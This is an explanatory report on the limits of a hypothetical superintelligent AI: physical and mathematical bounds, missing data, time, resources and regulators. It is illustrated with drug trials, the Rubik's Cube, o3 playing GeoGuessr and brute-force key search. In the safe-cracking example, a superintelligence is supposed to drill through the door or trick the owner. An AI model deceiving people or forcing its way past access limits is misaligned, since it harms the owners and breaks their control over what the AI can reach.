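# Limits on what a superintelligent AI could do: physical, data, economic and institutional constraints

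## What it means to say that a superintelligence cannot do something

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one yet, but several companies intend to, and forecasters disagree about whether such a system could, for example, cure a particular disease within a year or predict an election. In this report, a denial is a claim that a superintelligence cannot perform some named task, and a constraint is anything, other than a lack of intelligence, that stops or delays a task. Much of the disagreement is about which constraints justify a denial. The discussion goes badly when people define "superintelligence" differently, and worse when they define "cannot" differently.

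### How high the bar is

Many writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field people care about. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, doesn't meet this definition because it was superhuman at chess but useless for anything else. The definition doesn't specify which humans the system has to beat, or by how much.

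*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, uses a thought experiment to define superintelligence. Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a whole research field or a large corporation, spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence reliably does better than this group and finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Without the 2010 cut-off, the human team could spend its ten years building a superintelligence and then give it the problem, so no machine could ever meet the definition.

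*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), from the research group AI Impacts, uses a looser definition. It defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory, that still obeys the laws of physics. Heninger and Johnson chose this definition because they wanted to prove limits. If a mind with unlimited ability to think fails at a task, then so does every lesser mind. But the DeepMind system might fail at tasks that a smarter system could do, and it might fall far short of what unlimited thinking would allow.

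Definitions of this kind can settle what a superintelligence could do without any evidence. Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligence as superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Suppose "tasks" includes bringing a new medicine to patients, and the ten-year team could manage that. Then a system that works ten times as fast would, by definition, bring the medicine to patients in one year, however long clinical trials take. A system that needed longer would not count as a superintelligence. On this reading, any claim that a superintelligence could not do such a task that fast is false or self-contradictory because of the definition, not because of any fact about medicine.

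Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they list the passage of real time among its limits. Their definition is also comparative, and a machine can outperform ten thousand experts without succeeding at the task, if the experts fail and the machine fails a little less badly.

The theory behind their definition, loosely borrowed from a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, supports the same point. That measure scores an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. The weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes the task. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no actual computer could run. No agent has a higher weighted average than AIXI, but some can do better than it on particular tasks. So even the highest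 possible intelligence on this measure does not guarantee any particular level of performance on a given task.

The remedy is to define the system by its cognitive abilities and leave open what it can achieve with them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does this for human-level AI by testing cognitive abilities and setting aside motor skills, sensors and the spread of AI through the economy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), call "intelligence" and "superintelligence" slippery concepts and instead distinguish capability from power, where power is the ability to change one's surroundings. Under either approach, how much a system's thinking can achieve in the world is a question to investigate. The definition at the top of this section includes the word "cognitive" for this reason.

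### What "can" takes for granted

The word "can" also causes trouble. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) that "can" always means "can, given certain facts", and that speakers rarely spell out which facts. In his example, an ape can't speak Finnish because its larynx and nervous system don't allow it. Lewis could speak Finnish given only the facts about his anatomy, but not given the further fact that he had never learned the language. Both statements are true, and a person may choose either set of facts, but may not switch between them in the middle of an argument.

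Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what a superintelligence could do, because they hold different things fixed. One says that it could design a vaccine in an afternoon, holding fixed only the laws of chemistry. The other says that it couldn't, holding fixed the number of laboratories and the need to test the vaccine on people.

Philosophers distinguish between general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes as the general ability to serve. She lacks the specific ability because she doesn't have the things she needs. Similarly, a superintelligence without a laboratory may have the general ability to run an experiment but lack the specific ability.

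Lewis's account needs some repair. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, takes it to mean that someone can do a thing, relative to some facts, whenever doing it is logically compatible with those facts. That standard is too weak. Speaking a language one never learned involves no logical contradiction, but it doesn't happen. And speaking Finnish is compatible with the fact that Donald Trump is President, but nobody would conclude that, relative to that fact, Garrett can speak Finnish. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence cannot do something should therefore name facts that bear on the task and the regularities that lead from those facts to failure. For example, someone who points out that there is no data on a task should also give a reason to think that the task needs the data.

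Some facts should never be held fixed when judging what is possible. Lewis warned against the fatalist, who holds fixed the fact that something will not happen and concludes that it can't. In Garrett's example, a garden gate stood open all day on 1 May 1921. Nobody closed it, but it doesn't follow that a passer-by with working hands was unable to. Similarly, even a well-founded forecast that no superintelligence will do something is not by itself a reason why it can't.

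A single success doesn't prove an ability, because it may be luck. The encyclopedia includes an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, in which a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Similarly, a system that guesses one election result correctly hasn't shown that it can predict elections. When people ask whether a superintelligence can do something, they usually want to know whether it could do it more or less reliably, on request.

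In notes dated January 2001, Lewis tried another account, in which a person is able to do something if there is no obstacle to it. An obstacle is a "robust preventer", meaning something that would cause failure and would not go away if things were slightly different. This suits constraints well because it excludes flukes. A worldwide shortage of laboratories is a better reason to say that a superintelligence cannot run an experiment than one laboratory being closed for a holiday. Garrett objects that the new account misses plain impossibilities, since nothing causes a person to fail at sitting and standing at the same moment. The objection is fair, and it suggests keeping both accounts, with logical incompatibility covering what mathematics forbids and robust preventers covering most other limits.

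### A drug in one year

Suppose a disease kills 10% of patients within five years under the best current treatment. The task is to produce a drug that cuts the figure to 8%, prove that it does so, and get it approved, all within one year.

The improvement is modest but worth having. Among 1,000 patients, 80 would die within five years instead of the current 100, which is one fewer death for every fifty people treated. We couldn't detect this benefit from one patient's recovery, since nine in ten survive the five years anyway. "Proved" means that the evidence shows the reduction is real and not due to chance. The number of patients needed to show this can be calculated. "Approved" means that a public regulator allows doctors to prescribe the drug.

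Whether a superintelligence could get a new drug approved within a year, when the drug is meant to reduce deaths over five years, is a question with several parts. A person may be confident about one part and unsure about another. Someone has to find the molecule and manufacture it. The five-year effect can't be measured in one year, so someone also has to decide what would count as proof in the meantime, and a regulator has to agree.

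### Four groups of facts

The facts that a denial may hold fixed fall into four groups, and the drug touches all of them.

Some limits are laws of nature or mathematics. No signal can travel faster than light. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Genewein and colleagues' table of what would limit a superintelligence includes limits from physics, logic and computational complexity theory (which studies how much computing a problem needs). Nobody can change these facts, so they are the strongest grounds for saying that a superintelligence cannot do something. If human biology and chemistry mean that no molecule would lower deaths from this disease to 8%, then even a superintelligence would fail to find one.

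Other limits concern the information available. Kenny has an example that fits here, though he used it for a different purpose. He can, on request, pick a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, but he can't pick a red one on request. He lacks a fact about the cards, which he could learn by looking at them but not by having a better brain. Genewein and colleagues also list incomplete knowledge and the finite precision of measurements as limits.

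This group matters much more for some tasks than for others. Genewein and colleagues credit recent AI systems with a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof required a great deal of thinking but no new measurements. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra computing power greatly improves performance at theorem proving, coding and chess, but that most decisions concern societies, people, weather or markets, whose future remains uncertain partly because the information is incomplete. This claim is too broad to show how uncertain any given question is. The drug lies somewhere in between, because chemistry is better understood than politics, but nobody has yet seen what an untested molecule does to patients over five years.

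Missing information also affects what it means to choose well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which deals with predictions and medical treatment choices when data are missing, notes that decision theory does not rank its rules by intelligence. One rule averages over the possibilities according to how probable they seem, another guards against the worst case, and a third keeps the largest possible regret small. Two reasoners with the same gap in their data could follow different rules and prescribe different treatments without either making a mistake.

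A superintelligence would also need time and materials. Genewein and colleagues point out that the physical world runs in real time, so anyone who can't simulate an experiment precisely enough has to run it and wait for the result. Their examples include biological organisms and economies. Building things also takes time, energy and materials. The drug would require chemical plants, laboratory animals, hospital beds and sick people for some number of months. Unlike the speed of light, these limits can change. More money buys more laboratories, and a better simulation may make an experiment unnecessary.

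The last group is other people's choices. Patients decide whether to enrol in a trial, and regulators decide what evidence they will accept. Genewein and colleagues' table has no row for such choices, and a footnote puts legal and regulatory constraints outside the scope of their report. The fatalist's mistake is easiest to make with this group. "The regulator will refuse" is a prediction, and holding it fixed proves nothing. The regulator's current rules, its staff and the penalties for approving a harmful drug are present facts. A claim that a superintelligence cannot do something may hold those facts fixed, provided it also gives a reason to think they would survive a superintelligence's attempt to change them.

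The groups overlap. Learning what the drug does to patients takes time and hospital beds, and the patients have to consent, so a gap in the data also involves a shortage of inputs and depends on other people's choices. Sorting limits this way is still useful because it requires stating which fact would have to be different for the task to succeed.

### Never, not by then, not without

Claims that a superintelligence cannot do something also differ in strength. The strongest is that no superintelligence will ever do the task, whatever resources it has. A dated claim is only that the task cannot be done by a stated time. A conditional claim is that it cannot be done without certain resources, data or permissions.

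For the drug, "no molecule will ever lower deaths from this disease to 8%" is a denial of the first strength. "Nobody will have such a drug proved and approved within a year" is dated, and someone who makes this claim may still expect the drug in year six. "Not within a year, unless the regulator accepts something other than a count of deaths at five years" is both dated and conditional, so a reader knows to watch for a change in what the regulator accepts.

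The claim that a superintelligence cannot do something may mean that it never will, that it won't by a certain date, or that it won't without a certain resource. A single success at any time refutes the first claim. It refutes the second only if it comes by the deadline, and the third only if nobody supplied the missing resource. Something that will never happen also won't happen by any given date, but the reverse doesn't hold, and people make mistakes in both directions. Some take evidence that trials are slow to mean that AI will never cure a disease. Others show that no law of physics forbids the cure and conclude that it will arrive within a year of the superintelligence being built.

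General lists of limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could do a particular task. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their own table does not easily show whether one could "cure" ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. People disagree about what would justify saying that it cannot. On one view, the physics-only standard, the claim is justified only if the task would break a law of nature, because enough intelligence might solve or avoid any other obstacle. On the other view, missing data, scarce inputs, other people's incentives and slow institutions can also justify the claim, since, as *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* puts it, a "long causal chain" lies between gains in AI capability and their effects on society.

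## The view that only physical impossibility can justify a denial

The physicist David Deutsch gives the most rigorous defence of something like the physics-only standard. His argument is about knowledge in general and doesn't depend on AI.

### Forbidden by nature, or achievable with the right knowledge

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch sorts every conceivable transformation of physical objects into three kinds. Some never happen because a law of nature forbids them, such as sending a message faster than light. Some happen without any help, as when hydrogen gathers into stars. Others happen only where the necessary knowledge exists. Turning air and water into a tree takes knowledge stored in the tree's genes, and turning raw materials into a radio telescope takes knowledge in people's brains. Deutsch claims that there are no other kinds, and therefore that someone with the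 right knowledge could achieve any transformation that the laws of nature don't forbid.

Deutsch argues by contradiction. He supposes that no law forbids some transformation, but that nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew. This permanent failure would be a regularity in nature that people could test by trying. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, which would itself be a law of nature or a consequence of one. A law would therefore forbid the transformation, which contradicts the assumption that no law does.

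The argument depends heavily on the premise that every regularity has an explanation, which Deutsch assumes and no experiment could establish. Barnum (2012), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity* for physicists, calls Deutsch's conclusions "often sweeping" and gives this one as an example. The phrase "whatever they knew" also makes the claim hard to refute. A million failed attempts at a task don't count against it, since the next person might have a better idea.

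Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, turned the dichotomy into a proposal for a new branch of physics. He calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and how repeatedly something could perform it, even if we have too little knowledge or wealth to do it ourselves. Deutsch thinks past disputes about controlled fusion, immortality and the future of computer chips had more to do with the participants' intuitions than with science. A valid argument for impossibility, he writes, "must ultimately rely on some law of nature". In an Edge conversation of the same name, Deutsch (2012) admitted that he catches himself looking for things we can't do even though no law stops us, but he maintained that "there isn't a third possibility".

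Deutsch's "laws of nature" include both the equations that govern particles and exact laws about large collections of things, such as the second law of thermodynamics, even where nobody has derived them from the behaviour of the parts. So if an exact law limited how well anyone could forecast a society, it would justify a denial too. But he points out that historians don't necessarily look for laws of that kind.

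### Ruling out every route

Showing that something can't be done is harder than showing that it can, because it requires ruling out every method, including those nobody has thought of, rather than finding one that works. Deutsch illustrates the difficulty with a perpetual motion machine. An engineer might explain that the machine won't work because a certain axle exerts too little torque on a wheel, or because it would violate the conservation of energy. Both explanations are true, but an inventor who had heard only the first would redesign the axle, whereas the conservation law rules out every possible design. People who hold the physics-only standard suspect that most other grounds for denial, like the axle explanation, rule out only particular methods.

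The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point about engineering in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that one success is enough, even if a thousand other ways of building something fail. Many aircraft designs from the seventeenth century and earlier couldn't fly, but that only showed good designs were hard to find.

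A calculation shows how strong this can be. Suppose there are 1,000 independent ways to attempt a task, each with a 1% chance of working. The chance that they all fail is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. But routes often share a step. If all 1,000 need the same ingredient, and there is a 30% chance that nobody can obtain it, the chance of failure is at least 30% however many routes there are. The drug from the previous section has a shared step, because the five-year wait to count deaths is the same whichever molecule a superintelligence picks.

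Scott Alexander (2025), in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, illustrates the search argument with a chimpanzee that has climbed a tree. It might feel safe from humans because it could never foresee arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. Our own sense of what is impossible may be just as unreliable. Alexander also gives the sceptics' reply that the step from chimpanzee to human may have been a one-off. On this view, humans can already imagine starships, even though they can't build them, so an AI that built one would impress us but wouldn't have done something we could never have imagined.

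Alexander thought he had found real evidence on the question when he watched o3, then OpenAI's latest model, play GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a photograph was taken. The journalist Kelsey Piper had shown o3 a picture of a beach, and it named the right one, in Monterey, California. Alexander then tried some harder pictures, all but one of them old photographs of his own that weren't online. He mirrored every picture and re-saved it to remove hidden location data.

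| Picture | Where it was | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, but a point about 110 miles away |
| Rocks and the flag of an invented country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Correct, to within its stated 8 km |
| A student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, offered only as a typical example |
| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
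| A close-up of brown river water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges |
| The house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The photograph of rocks in Nepal is the best result for the search argument. Rocks contain enough information to locate a photograph, though many people would have said that nobody could do it. o3 failed to locate a close-up of grass, which may not contain enough information for anyone to place it, since lawns look alike in many places. For the picture of river water, the Mekong was only o3's fourth guess, partly because it factored in a recent change in the river's colour caused by dams. When Alexander added that the picture dated from 2008, the Mekong became its first guess, although it still placed the picture more than a thousand miles from the right spot. The date helped where more thinking about the original picture had not.

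It's also unclear how far beyond human ability o3 was. Sam Patterson, an expert player, lost to it only narrowly, and a few people who tried the same pictures beat its score. Alexander suspected that those pictures were too easy, and noted that Patterson hadn't used Piper's long set of instructions for the model. But Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, later tested those instructions and found that they didn't help. Alexander ended up somewhat reassured, because o3 seemed to rely on clues that people can understand, such as plants, sky and rock. The experiment is good evidence that people underrate what a skilled observer can get from a picture, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would have abilities we can't conceive of.

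Another weakness of the chimpanzee comparison is that it doesn't help predict when something will happen, though it is a reason to distrust claims that it never will. Humans had existed for roughly 300,000 years before anyone built a helicopter, so a chimpanzee that predicted "no human will reach me by flying machine this century" would have been right in every century except the most recent ones.

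### Experts who said it would never happen

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor on 2 December 1942, nine years after the speech.

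Rutherford had a good reason for what he said. Physicists at the time fired particles at atoms, and so few particles hit a nucleus that the apparatus used far more energy than it released. He was right about that method, but he spoke as though he had ruled out every other method too. In a chain reaction, each split nucleus releases the particles that split the next ones, so nobody has to keep firing particles.

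Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, told Truman in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off, and added that he spoke as an expert in explosives. Truman recorded the remark in his memoirs. The first test succeeded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Leahy is a weaker example than Rutherford because his expertise was in chemical explosives, which work on different principles, and many of the physicists building the bomb expected it to work. His mistake is a reason to check whether an expert's knowledge covers the task in question.

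Stories like these are the basis for the writer Arthur C. Clarke's well-known maxim that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, "he is very probably wrong." A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes a similar argument for superintelligence itself, which is that aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets once seemed out of reach but physics permitted them, so superintelligence should be no different.

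The examples are a biased sample because people choose them after they know how things turned out. Suppose experts made 1,000 confident denials over a century and 20 of them failed. Those 20 would be enough to fill a chapter, even though the experts were right 98% of the time. Hardly anyone writes about a patent examiner who correctly turned down a perpetual motion machine. To find out how reliable expert denials are, someone would have to collect them before the outcomes were known and then count the successes as well as the failures.

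Failed promises would be just as easy to list. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He overestimated the same source of energy that Rutherford had dismissed.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more careful claim. They grant that sceptics are often right that a technology is further away than the keenest optimists believe, but they think claims that something will never happen tend to fail. They limit this to concrete tasks in the world, where any method counts as success and where people already know that the laws of physics permit the result. The last condition excludes many cases. Would-be inventors of the aeroplane could see from birds that flight was possible, but nobody has seen a molecule that lowers deaths from our imaginary disease by the required amount, so the record of failed denials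 doesn't show that one exists.

Deutsch can't make much use of this record of failed denials. Expecting the next denial to fail because earlier ones did is reasoning by induction, and Barnum notes that Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in rejecting induction as invalid.

### The Rubik's Cube test

In July 2023, a discussion of AI on Twitter led to a challenge to write an argument that even a superintelligence would very probably be unable to solve a Rubik's Cube. The challenge was about the cube because we already know it can be solved. Popular Science's *One more thing artificial intelligence can beat you at* reports that the 2019 champion, Philipp Weyer, could do it in less than seven seconds. An argument that implies a superintelligence would fail at the cube is flawed because it proves too much, as philosophers say, and it is no better when someone uses it about cancer or elections.

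The pseudonymous essayist Gwern answered the challenge with *On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers*, a satire of about 23,000 words that the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in June 2024. Gwern's instructions to the model included a long list of stock objections to AI, such as that it uses too much energy, lacks real understanding and has too little data, and that regulation will stop it. The satire copies an earlier joke, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), which offers seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that biologists don't fully understand how people grow, so engineers could never build anything bigger than a person. Another is that there are many ways to measure size, so "larger than a human" has no meaning.

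A problem can be solvable even when it has too many possible answers to search through. A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, and a computer that examined a billion of them every second would need almost 1,400 years to check them all. People solve the cube by learning short sequences of turns that move a few pieces and leave the others where they were. The common, seemingly mathematical argument that no amount of intelligence could solve a problem with so many possible answers therefore assumes that exhaustive search is the only way. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes a related point about the mathematics of computing, where results about hard problems typically concern methods that must work on every case, while a particular case may have a shortcut.

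A more specific denial is that no superintelligence can solve every scrambled Rubik's cube in 19 turns or fewer. In 2010 Tomas Rokicki and three colleagues completed a computer-assisted proof that 20 turns are always enough, and mathematicians already knew of an arrangement that needs all 20. This denial passes the test because it rests on a fact about the cube that explains the failure, and it doesn't rule out anything people have already done. That fact is mathematical rather than physical, but defenders of the physics-only standard are unlikely to object to that.

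Missing information can also justify a denial. Suppose a superintelligence gets one photograph of a thoroughly scrambled cube, showing three of its six faces, and has to write down a sequence of turns that will solve it. Three of the cube's edge pieces are completely hidden and could change places in a cycle without altering the photograph, so at least three arrangements look the same. Each sequence solves only one of them, so the system will succeed at most a third of the time, however intelligent it is. The denial is conditional, because the system could solve the cube easily if someone turned it over and took another photograph.

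The test also exposes bad arguments on the other side. "Experts have been wrong before" and "we are like the chimpanzee in the tree" don't refer to any particular task. If they were enough to show that a superintelligence might cure every disease next year, they would also be enough to show that it might build a perpetual motion machine.

### Time and resources are part of the task

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch applies his dichotomy to a transformation "to be performed in a given time with given resources". Changing the time or the resources therefore changes the task, and may change whether it is possible. People sometimes misread the dichotomy as meaning that deadlines and shortages are mere details.

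In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch considers the task of turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into at least a mass *M* of gold, using no more than an amount of energy *E*. Relativity makes this impossible whenever *E* < (*M* − *m*)*c*², where *c* is the speed of light. Making a kilogram of gold from half a kilogram of hydrogen takes at least 4.5 × 10¹⁶ joules, about as much as an eleven-megaton hydrogen bomb releases. A superintelligence with less energy than that can't do it, but one with much more perhaps can. So a law of nature can support a conditional denial as well as an absolute one.

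A deadline can also make a task impossible. It may be possible to cure a disease, but a trial that counts deaths at five years cannot show within one year that a new drug works. Anyone who accepts Deutsch's dichotomy can still deny that a task can be done by a given date.

Deutsch also distinguishes a task from what he calls its "pharaonic" version, which includes obtaining the resources and building the equipment. The name refers to the pharaoh in the Bible who made the Israelites find their own materials for making bricks. Deutsch accepts that whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on local conditions. People who ask what a superintelligence could do in its first year usually mean something like the pharaonic version, because the system would have to start with existing laboratories, factories and power stations.

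A particular system may also lack the knowledge that would make a task achievable. Suppose a safe opens with a random ten-digit code that only its owner knows, and locks for good after three wrong attempts. Entering the correct digits breaks no law of nature, so opening the safe is achievable given the right knowledge. But a superintelligence that has to guess the code has a 3 in 10 billion chance of success. It might do better to drill through the door or trick the owner, and a flat claim that it cannot open the safe should account for those methods. Whether they work depends on whether it has a drill and how easily the owner is fooled.

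Deutsch does not claim that people, or machines, will acquire the right knowledge by any particular date. In a later chapter, *The Principle of Optimism*, he describes optimism as a way of "explaining failure, not prophesying success". When we try to improve something and fail, he writes, it is always because "we did not know enough, in time".

### What Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI say

Critics sometimes attribute the physics-only standard to people who warn about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares do rely on physics to argue that there is much room above human ability. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they note that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Even if matching one neural signal took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person.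 They expect machines to be able to approach the physical limits on minds.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* says that showing something to be physically possible "is no proof that engineers will be able to do it". It suggests, only as a best guess, that a superintelligence could work out how to build machines from individual atoms. Critics dispute this guess, partly because the work might need experiments. The paper adds that the case for danger doesn't depend on it.

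Yudkowsky and Soares make a further concession in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. A civilisation of minds that thought a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because it would sometimes have to wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. They then argue that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than people assume, which is a claim about how much a constraint matters, and evidence could count for or against it. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* uses the concession to argue that a system which has to learn from the world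 must also deal with markets and societies that react to what it does.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, takes a similar position. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that AI progress won't stop at the human level, and that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. Neither claim implies that the laws of physics are the only limits on what a superintelligence could do by a given date. Heninger and Johnson built physical law into their definition of a superintelligence, then looked for other things it couldn't do. Few people in this debate hold the physics-only standard without qualification, although many use it in passing to dismiss an objection.

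### Who has to prove what

Suppose someone says that AI will cure a particular disease by 2030, and a listener doubts it. The person who made the forecast has to give reasons to believe it. The listener does not have to name a law of physics that forbids the cure, though that would be a fair demand if the listener had said the cure would never happen.

Those reasons have to cover every step. Suppose the drug example takes five steps, from finding a molecule to getting approval. If each step has an 80% chance of being finished on time, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five are is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33%. Several routes to the goal or a faster system would raise that figure, but the forecaster has to argue for them. A listener who puts the chance at 10% also has to give reasons, but doesn't have to show that success would break a law of nature.

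Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He argues that no good explanation can give even the probability of an outcome that will depend heavily on new knowledge. People in 1900 didn't consider nuclear power or the internet unlikely, because they hadn't conceived of either. Taken strictly, this rules out both "AI will cure the disease by 2030" and "AI won't". It still allows the statement that counting deaths over five years takes five years. Most forecasters reject so strict a rule because people need estimates to make plans. But anyone who uses Deutsch's argument to dismiss a sceptic's doubts can't consistently announce a date for the cure.

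How much proof to ask for also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In a footnote to their satire, Garfinkel and colleagues say they set out to show that supersized machines are impossible, and not merely unlikely to arrive soon, because many of the academics who worry about such machines already accept that they are unlikely soon. Those academics still think it worth preparing for unlikely events, as people do when they wear seatbelts. An engineer who wants to leave out a safeguard because an AI "cannot" do what it guards against should have to rule out every route that anyone can think of, and allow for some that nobody has thought of. A health service that wants to cancel its drug trials because it expects AI to cure the disease by 2030 should have to show, step by step, how the cure will arrive in time.

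## What physics and mathematics rule out

Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, but most well-known limits on computing rule out less than people expect.

### Energy, speed and distance

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated the minimum heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before, which reduces the cell's possible states from two to one and so lowers its disorder. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder can't fall, so the computer must release enough heat to raise the disorder of its surroundings by at least as much. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

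Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that energy also limits the speed of computation. A physical system with average energy *E*, measured from its lowest possible energy, can pass through at most 4*E*/*h* fully distinct states per second, where *h* is Planck's constant. A computer that could use all the energy in one kilogram of matter (*E* = *mc*²) could therefore take about 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second, compared with about 10¹⁸ for the fastest supercomputers.

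The speed of light limits how large a fast computer can be. If half of a superintelligence ran on one side of the Earth and half on the other, a message between them would take at least 42 milliseconds, even if it travelled straight through the planet. An ordinary processor completes more than 100 million cycles in that time. The two halves could work in parallel, but they couldn't exchange data at every step without long delays.

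### Trying every key

These limits are so far above present technology that few tasks come near them. One that does is breaking a cipher by testing every key. A 256-bit key is a string of 256 zeros and ones, so there are 2²⁵⁶ of them, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. Suppose a computer at room temperature erases only one bit for each key it tests, which is generous, since a real test takes thousands of operations. At the Landauer bound, the whole search costs

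2²⁵⁶ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over its lifetime of roughly ten billion years. The search would need almost three trillion times that much energy. Even if the computer were cooled to the temperature of deep space, the search would need the lifetime output of about 25 billion Suns.

For a 128-bit key, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁸ joules, or 270 terawatt-hours, which is close to a year's electricity for Britain. The Landauer bound alone therefore doesn't rule out trying every key, but nobody could do it today because computers use far more energy than the bound requires.

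Landauer's minimum doesn't rule out searching even 256-bit keys, because it applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation without erasing its intermediate results, by keeping a record of its steps and then running them backwards to clear the record. Such a reversible computer has no minimum energy use per step. The Margolus–Levitin bound would still limit its speed. At that limit, a one-kilogram machine testing one key per step would need about 500 million times the age of the universe to test every key, but a machine with the mass of the Earth would need only 36 seconds. Neither bound forbids a machine of that size, though nobody knows how to build one.

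A quantum computer could use a method Lov Grover published in 1996 to find the right key in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, here about 2¹²⁸. That completely changes the energy calculation, but the search would still be impractical. The steps have to follow one another, so at a billion steps a second they would take around 10²² years, and a million quantum computers working together would be only a thousand times faster. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum method that can only test keys does substantially better than Grover's.

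A mathematical shortcut would matter far more, as it does with the Rubik's Cube. The newspaper puzzle in which each letter stands for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but people solve it by looking for common letters and short words. Modern ciphers have no pattern as obvious as that, but researchers do find weaknesses in them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to improve on known attacks. One attack significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme for signing digital documents. Another works against a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use.

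Physics therefore rules out testing 2²⁵⁶ keys one after another on a computer that erases information as it goes. Someone might still read the message by finding a flaw in the cipher or bribing the person who holds the key.

A superintelligence could not break a one-time pad from the encrypted text alone. This cipher uses a random key that is as long as the message and is never used again. Every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so the text reveals nothing about the message except its length. The protection fails if someone copies the key.

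### Theorems about every case

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H's answer is yes, D runs for ever, and otherwise D stops. When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

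Turing's theorem rules out a method that can tell whether any given program will stop, but people can still settle the question for one program at a time, even a difficult one. For example, a short program can check the whole numbers in turn against a certain inequality and stop if it finds one that breaks it. This program runs for ever exactly when the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true. For many years nobody knew whether it would stop. In November 2026 Anthropic proved the generalised form of the hypothesis, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), so we now know that the program runs for ever.

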